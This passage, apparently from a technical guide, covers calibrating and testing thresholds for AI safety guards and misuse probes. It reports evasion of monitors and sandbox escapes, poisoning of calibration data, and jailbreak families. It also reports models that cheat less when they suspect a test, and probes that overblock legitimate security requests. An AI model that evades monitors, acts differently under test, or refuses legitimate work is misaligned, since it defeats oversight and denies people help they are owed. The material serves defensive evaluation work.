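Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 37%. An update then multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5. The AUROC stays at 0.92, but at the same threshold the false-alarm rate rises to 6.4% and the catch rate to 68%. If the update had only added 0.5, the false-alarm rate would have risen to 3.4%.

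The researchers recorded predictions for 63 combinations of update and model layer before scoring them. The full model predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of combinations, compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed only a shift. Many combinations were easy to predict because the rate barely changed. Among the 22 in which it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 77.3% and the shift-only version in 40.9%. The full model can explain changes only after the fact, because it needs the mean and spread of the new scores.

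#### Checking an update without labels

A developer can obtain that mean and spread by running stored benign prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim turned this into a check that needs no new labels. It assumes the scores follow a bell curve, estimates the share above the threshold before and after the update, and raises an alarm if the share has at least doubled or fallen by at least half. They compared it with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update and layer.

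| Check | Damaging updates flagged | Other updates passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the change in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from the mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, so most teams can use the count. Neither method is exact. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% budget, only about ten lie above the threshold before the update, and chance can easily change a number that small.

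When Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer reached 1.6 times its target. The same amount of training on a safety dataset took it to 21 times the target. They interpret this as safety training pushing benign prompts towards the side of the probe that represents harm. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that an update meant to make a model safer can make the probe's threshold unreliable.

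#### Re-setting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the developer can compute a new 1% threshold from the stored prompts' scores on the updated model. In all nine cases in the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the new threshold would not correct for a change in what users ask.

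Re-setting the threshold did not always restore the catch rate. In the case with the largest rise, the catch rate was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% after the re-set. On a second dataset, the same update raised the catch rate from 71.3% to 89.4%, and the re-set lowered it to 62.6%. In the other seven cases, the catch rate after the re-set was close to its original level or above it. The researchers knew this only because they had labelled harmful prompts to score, since the catch rate can't be measured on benign prompts.

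### From chat to robot instructions

Moving a guard to a new domain changes both the benign traffic and the dangers. Karne and Balaji (2026) moved three text guards from chat to robotics in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. Their robots run on models that turn instructions into movements and have no way to refuse, so a guard has to catch harmful requests before the robot acts on them.

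The tasks were ordinary kitchen jobs, such as turning on a stove, with a reason attached. For each job, the researchers wrote a harmless reason and three versions of a harmful one, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or stated bluntly as the goal. They set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts, and later recalibrated it to flag one of 71 benign robot instructions.

| Guard | Implied harm flagged: chat threshold | Implied harm flagged: robot threshold | Stated harm flagged: chat threshold | Stated harm flagged: robot threshold |
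|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 27% | 33% | 84% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 33% | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 4% | 2% | 14% |

With the chat thresholds, the guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt requests and none of the 51 harmless ones. A team that watched only for false alarms, or tested only with blunt requests, would have seen nothing wrong. Human annotators recognised the implied harm in 82% of the instructions they read, so it was detectable.

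Recalibration fixed much of the failure on stated harm, where the guards already ranked harmful instructions above harmless ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98. Qwen3Guard's low figure was partly due to chance in a small sample. When the researchers let it flag two of the 71 benign instructions instead of one, the share of robot runs that completed a stated-harm task without raising an alarm fell from 85% to 19%.

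Implied harm was harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.95. At false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, the robot completed 50% to 90% of these tasks without an alarm. Allowing false alarms on about 10% of benign instructions reduced that share to between 13% and 62%. No threshold gave both few misses and few false alarms. Whether the higher false-alarm rate is worthwhile depends on how disruptive it is to stop the robot.

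### New attacks on a computer network

In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) tested the same abstention threshold on two collections of network traffic. A small neural network classified each event as normal activity or a known type of attack, and abstained when every class had a probability below 0.5. By Chow's rule, this threshold is right if the probabilities are correct and abstaining is half as bad as a mistake. To simulate a new danger, Santillana left one attack type out of training and tested the network on it, repeating this for every attack type in each collection.

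On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the network abstained on 3% to 92% of the unseen attacks, depending on the type. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, it almost never abstained on unseen attacks and usually classified them as normal traffic, often with a probability above 99.9%.

Santillana then tried thresholds up to 0.99. On UNSW-NB15, the strictest raised average abstention on unseen attacks from 37.5% to 97.3%, although it would also defer every ordinary event about which the network was less than 99% sure. On CIC-IDS2017, the same threshold reached only 17.8%, so no threshold in the tested range would have been adequate there. Port scans, in which an attacker tries one network entry point after another, illustrate the problem because each attempt can look like a normal connection and only the sequence reveals the attacker. Santillana concludes that no threshold is portable, and the results support that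 conclusion well for this score.

Training on labelled examples of the missing attacks helped where a new threshold could not, though the attacks were then no longer unknown. After Santillana added the examples as outliers, average abstention on UNSW-NB15 rose from 37.5% to 87.9% at the original threshold of 0.5. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, but the average AUROC of a separate output that distinguishes attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.78 to 0.97.

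### Harmless requests about dangerous subjects

A guard may also fail by reacting to a request's subject instead of what it asks for. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five language models to separate plainly harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and set the thresholds on harmful examples to catch about 95% of them. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a subject and had similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware for an authorised investigation.

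The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which only sound dangerous. A developer who had checked for overblocking only with XSTest would have missed the problem.

Recalibration did not fix this. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using labelled pairs and tested them on other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, where guessing gives 50%. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped too much, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.86, down from more than 0.99 on the original task. Other types of classifier trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

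The models' activations did contain the information needed to separate the pairs. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on labelled pairs from three of the models, the average error on other pairs fell to between 4% and 11%. The original probes had learned to recognise dangerous subjects because that was enough to tell their training examples apart. Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz reviewed them, so real requests might be easier or harder to separate. But a company that serves security researchers or doctors should expect a similar problem.

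### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind and Reflection AI

Two developers have published tests of probes that detect cyber misuse of their own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and chose thresholds on other short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

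| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest token scores, added over 20 parts of the probe | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any ten consecutive tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

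The first two probes fail in opposite ways because of how they combine token scores. Averaging can miss a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high-scoring token, even if the prompt is harmless. Kramár and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the probe instead of the threshold. The version with ten-token averages did nearly as well on long prompts as the one trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as a probe trained only on short ones.

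This fix for length did not carry over to other changes. The ten-token probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another AI had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least confident to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either alone, but these estimates were highly uncertain.

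*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports thresholds that transferred better. Its probe monitors Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, while Beam works as an agent. Thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions had a false-alarm rate of 5.44% on new sessions from the same sources, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers also set thresholds with a stricter 1% limit and applied both sets, unchanged, to outside data.

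| Outside test | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Benign security requests flagged | 2.00% | 5.73% |
| Harmful security requests caught | 67.6% | 78.7% |

The false-alarm rate stayed near or below its target in three of the four outside measurements and doubled in the fourth. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, some from real deployments. The validation data included difficult benign sessions, which makes the thresholds conservative for routine coding. A team that recalibrated on its own coding sessions could use more of its false-alarm budget and would probably catch more misuse.

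The catch rate changed more than the false-alarm rate. The 5% setting caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions from the original sources, compared with 78.7% of the outside requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first counts passages within long sessions and the second counts single requests. Alfano and colleagues also replayed an automated red team's successful attacks on Beam. At the 5% setting, the probe would have cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, and the red team had no feedback from the probe, which would have helped it find more.

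## Testing whether a threshold will transfer

Before deployment, developers can test whether a threshold will transfer. A planned series of checks can't cover every future danger, but it can show under which changes the threshold keeps working and how high its miss rate could still be.

### Stating the claim

A claim that the guard works can be tested only if it specifies the traffic, the kinds of danger, the model version, and the deferral rates for harmless and dangerous requests. The assistant's developers might write, "With the current model and guard, the threshold defers on at most 1% of harmless requests in English, and on at least 80% of requests from any family of jailbreak." They should write this before they see any results, so that they can't choose the traffic or the families on which the threshold happened to do well.

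Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for such a test. The sample must be large enough, the test cases must resemble those in deployment, and good results must not depend on the particular examples used. Statistics can settle only the first. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives safety certificates for agents, similarly notes that the certificates rest on assumptions that the audits behind them do not test.

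### Leaving out whole families

Developers can imitate a new kind of attack by leaving out one attack family at a time. They train the guard without that family, set and freeze the threshold using benign data, and then score the family they left out. Each retrained guard scores inputs differently, so it needs its own threshold, but the procedure and the false-alarm budget stay the same. If the developers also tune settings on attacks, they need the three-group split described under leakage, with whole attack families in place of animals.

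*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on how the data is split between training and testing. A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override those of an application's developer. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and trained a small language model to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. When the test set was a random tenth of the training pool, accuracy was 100%. But 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt. The classifier caught only 18.2% of attacks disguised by encodings or reversed text.

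A guard sometimes passes this kind of test easily. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), the AdvGuard detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms, when each of four attack families was left out in turn. But all four families try to extract an application's hidden instructions, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble the next new attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a harder test that leaves out whole datasets, after removing duplicates across datasets and fixing one threshold at a low false-alarm rate.

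Developers should report the result for the worst family as well as the mean. The table uses results from *Beyond AUROC* for MTK, the detector that compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples. The thresholds came from real users' prompts and a 5% budget.

| Chat model | Mean catch rate, 12 families | Best family | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.0% | Jailbreaks collected from users, 96.3% | Requests in Zulu, 3.4% |
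| Llama 3 | 74.2% | AutoDAN, 95.6% | SAA, 0.2% |
| Mistral | 60.8% | SAA, 100% | AutoDAN, 10.8% |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | nanoGCG, 92.2% | SAA, 2.6% |

SAA and nanoGCG add an optimised string of text to a request, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates. The best and worst attack families on Llama 3 swap places on Mistral, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another. A good result may also be luck. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's stored examples, its catch rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. A team whose detector relies on stored examples should therefore repeat the test with several draws of those examples.

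### The rule of three

Suppose a threshold catches every dangerous case in a test. If its true miss rate is *q* and the test has *m* independent cases, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *q*)ᵐ. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ᵐ = 0.05, so *m* · ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, which gives the *rule of three*, *q* ≈ 3/*m*. To show that the miss rate is at most 1%, a threshold must catch about 300 cases in a row, or 299 by the exact formula.

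The rule is also standard in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that no trial participant suffered, including within age and sex groups. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan tests of agents that operate computer networks, and concludes that supporting a claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs per condition.

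Anthropic's test of auto mode used 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Even if it had caught all 52, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would have been 5.6%. With one miss, the limit would have been 8.8%.

A perfect benchmark score is much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. Kaur considers a model that never gives a harmful answer on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

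Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers would be for distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however high its success rate.

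A reported zero should also come with the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' published results and found zeros reported without it. A "0%" may also be a small number rounded down. Other results came from tests that allowed up to 30 attempts at each task, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent trials.

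### How 1,000 prompts can count as five

Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to classifiers. For groups of equal size it is

1 + (*B* − 1)ρ,

where *B* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

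A set of 1,000 prompts in five families of 200 provides about as much information as 48 independent prompts if ρ is 0.1, and about as much as ten if ρ is 0.5. If every family passes or fails as a whole, it provides as much as five. The public SAA prompts are close to that extreme, since all 500 share one underlying request and differ mainly in the added string.

When predicting whether a threshold will catch a sixth family, the relevant sample size is the number of families already tested. If the threshold catches all five completely, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, on the share of future families that could escape. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 families, all caught. Both limits assume that future families arise in the same way as the tested ones, which is doubtful because attackers can try several methods and keep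 the one that works.

The usual correction for grouped data doesn't help after a perfect score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for related questions, but it depends on differences between scores, so it is zero when every score is the same, however few families there are. Developers should count independent units instead. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) bases its formal claim on 20 components with no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same results more finely gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper presents that figure only as a description.

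Benign data can have the same problem if a few heavy users sent most of the requests. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the loss in effective sample size depends on where the threshold lies. In one collection, 1,000 related rows were as informative as about 217 independent ones for estimating the median, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Developers should therefore calculate the effective sample size at the percentile they use.

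### Auditing the cases the system handled

Tests cover only dangers that somebody thought of. To find others, developers can audit a random sample of the requests the system handled, but this is expensive when danger is rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the guard misses half of those, one in 20,000 is a missed danger. The developers must audit about 60,000 requests to expect three misses, which would cost $300,000 at $5 per review. Even then, there is a 5% chance that they find none. If they find exactly three, the 95% interval for the true frequency of missed dangers runs from about one in 97,000 to one in 6,800.

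Developers can find more misses for the same money by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the system handles ten million requests, including 500 missed dangers, and 400 of those are among the 500,000 requests that score closest to the threshold. If the developers audit one in 20 of those 500,000 requests and one in 950 of the rest, they do 35,000 audits and can expect to find about 20 misses. The same number of audits spread evenly would find about two.

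To estimate the total, they weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a miss near the threshold counts as 20 and one from elsewhere counts as 950. The estimate is right on average, but a single audit will probably overlook the 100 *confident misses*, the dangerous requests that score far below the threshold. There is a 90% chance that it finds none of them, and the estimate will then be about 400. By the rule of three, even if 10,000 audits of the other 9.5 million requests find no misses, there could still be up to 2,850 confident misses. Santillana's classifier would produce misses of this kind, since it often gave unseen attacks a 99.9% probability of being normal traffic. Developers should therefore report the upper limit on misses among low-scoring requests separately, and always audit some of those requests.

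An audit also depends on how well the auditors recognise danger. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that recorded no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an automatic monitor that detects cheating on examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's totals as lower bounds because it may miss some instances.

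Automatic review makes much larger audits possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It omitted some transcripts from tests that had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but all four came from tests built by one partner, so this is weaker evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

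### Silent running and planted cases

Before a new rule takes effect, developers can run it silently. The guard records which live requests it would defer, while the existing rule makes the decisions. Reviewers check the recorded deferrals for false alarms. With 10,000 requests and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a threshold that was set on tidy prompts and flags 12% of real ones.

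A silent run can't show how people and agents will react to the new threshold. Blocked users rephrase their requests, attackers look for gaps, and blocked agents try other routes. The existing rule must also be safe enough to keep using during the run.

Developers can measure the catch rate in live operation by planting dangerous cases whose correct handling they know. Suppose they plant 50 varied cases a week and usually catch 90%. They expect five misses a week and investigate if there are ten or more. If the catch rate hasn't changed, they will investigate needlessly in about one week in 40. If it has fallen to 70%, they have a 96% chance of noticing within a week. Planted cases also test the human reviewers, as in Anthropic's comparison of testers with auto mode. The cases need harmless payloads or an isolated environment, so that a miss does no damage.

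Shire and Kim show why developers need labelled dangerous cases as well as benign ones. They imagined an attacker who controls a model update and wants a probe to miss one category of harm. They tried three categories, and for one of them the attack reduced detection in three of five runs without triggering either the AUROC check or the label-free check on stored benign prompts. A labelled set of harmful prompts from all three categories revealed the attack every time, though they added this check only after seeing the results.

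### When to recalibrate

The table gives possible triggers for the assistant, which receives 10,000 requests a day and has a 1% false-alarm budget.

| Signal | Investigate if | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Live requests deferred per day | Fewer than 70 or more than 130 | New dangers that score low |
| Stored benign prompts above the threshold after a model update | The number doubles or halves | Changes in what users ask |
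| Planted cases missed per week | 10 or more of 50 | Kinds of danger not planted |
| Dangerous requests found among those handled | Any | Harm that nobody noticed |

Chance alone should trigger the first alarm about once a year. Developers who check more often can use the monitors described earlier, whose error limits hold at any time. A new tool, country or prompt format should lead to a check even if no alarm has sounded.

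Attackers can exploit recalibration. Shire and Kim assumed that an attacker could replace 1% of the 1,000 stored benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones. After the developers reset the threshold on these prompts, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of the stored prompts depends on the ten or so highest scores, so ten harmful prompts are enough to move it. Developers should restrict who can change the stored prompts and read the highest-scoring ones before each reset. They also need to retest on dangerous cases after each reset, because restoring the false-alarm rate can lower the catch rate.

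### Using the first real cases

Once a new danger has appeared, even a few examples of it are valuable. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed *rapid response*, in which developers watch for new jailbreaks, use a language model to write many variants of each, and retrain the guard on the variants. This replaces trying to stop every jailbreak in advance. Some harm may occur before the guard is quickly retrained, so the strategy suits dangers whose first instance is tolerable.

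Later results support the idea but also show its drawbacks. Akhi added only 24 examples of two withheld attack types to the training set, and accuracy on a test of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more examples of the old types nor a larger model helped nearly as much. But the same generator produced the new examples and the test prompts, so an attacker who varies the method should be harder to stop. Repairs can also weaken other defences, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues repaired MTK's blind spot for SAA and when Anthropic strengthened auto mode.

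Developers should therefore rerun the whole set of families after each repair. They should also keep some of the new cases out of training to test the repair. The first cases found may be easier to catch than the rest, because somebody noticed them.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Average thresholded confidence, a method introduced in 2022, estimates a model's accuracy on new traffic without labels for that traffic. Developers first use old, labelled data to find the confidence level that the model exceeds as often as it is right. The share of new cases above that level is the predicted accuracy. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time on the old data and its confidence exceeds 0.62 in 90% of those cases, the level is 0.62. If only 80% of new cases exceed 0.62, the predicted accuracy is 80%.

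This method assumes that confidence and correctness keep roughly the same relation on new traffic. If the model meets a new kind of input and is confidently wrong, the method predicts high accuracy. Unlabelled data can't reveal the mistake, because the inputs and confidence levels would be the same if those answers were right.

Even if the assumption held, the prediction would be of little use for rare dangers. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, missing all of them instead of none lowers overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The share of requests deferred doesn't determine the catch rate either. Suppose the false-alarm rate is known to be 1% and the guard now defers 1.5% of traffic. It could be that 0.56% of requests are dangerous and the guard catches 90% of them, or that 5% are dangerous and it catches 11%. To calculate either the catch rate or the share of requests that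 are dangerous, developers need to know the other.

### When a model recognises the test

A capable model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

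A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently as a result. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made behaviour look better or worse.

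A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts agents to cheat. When the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but developers can run their own cases with and without such a cue, and treat any difference as a sign that their ordinary tests may overstate how well the system behaves.

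This matters most for an agent that decides for itself when to ask for help, since it could ask more readily under test. A separate guard has less opportunity to adapt, but the agent it watches may still behave differently when tested. Replayed sessions and cases planted in real work give fewer clues that a test is under way than an artificial task does.

AISI's tests also show why a claim must name the model version, since a catch rate measured on earlier models would have been badly out of date for Mythos 5.2. One monitor saw only the actions of an agent trying to escape from a weakly protected, simulated sandbox. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, even though AISI tested it without its usual safeguards, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

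### Rules that ignore the score

Some rules limit the damage from a wrong threshold because they don't use the score. Developers can require a person to approve every irreversible action, cap what an agent may spend, or delay deletions for a week. If every payment above $10,000 needs approval, a fraudulent invoice that the guard scores as harmless can cost at most $10,000. An attacker could send 100 smaller invoices, so developers also need a daily limit on the total.

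Such rules are expensive because they treat safe and dangerous actions alike. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 2% are irreversible, mandatory review means 200 reviews a day, which cost $1,000, and nearly all of them will be of harmless actions. Review also slows urgent work, and reviewers tire, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. Developers should therefore keep the list of reviewed actions short and make actions reversible where they can, since a backup doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

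The system must also enforce these rules for every way an action can be carried out. If a rule covers the delete command but not a script with the same effect, it has the same kind of gap as auto mode, which let file edits skip its classifier.

### A specimen report

The report below uses invented figures for the assistant to test the claim stated at the start of this section. The results support the claimed false-alarm rate but not the claimed catch rate, which fell below 80% for two families.

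| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Model version 4 and guard version 2; requests in English, October 2026 |
| Threshold | 84th-highest of 10,000 benign scores, frozen before testing |
| False alarms | 172 in a silent run on 20,000 benign requests: 0.86% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.0%) |
| Catch rate, families left out in turn | Mean 81% over eight families of 100 prompts; worst family 34%; six families reached 80% |
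| New families | If they resemble these eight, at least 40% would reach 80% (95% confidence) |
| Random audit | Two dangerous requests among 60,000 handled; true frequency at most one in 9,500 (95% confidence) |
| Planted cases | Four of 50 missed in the latest week |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, attackers who adapt to the guard's decisions |
| Rules that ignore the score | A person approves every payment and permanent deletion |
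| Valid until | Any change to the model, guard or tools, or any trigger for recalibration |
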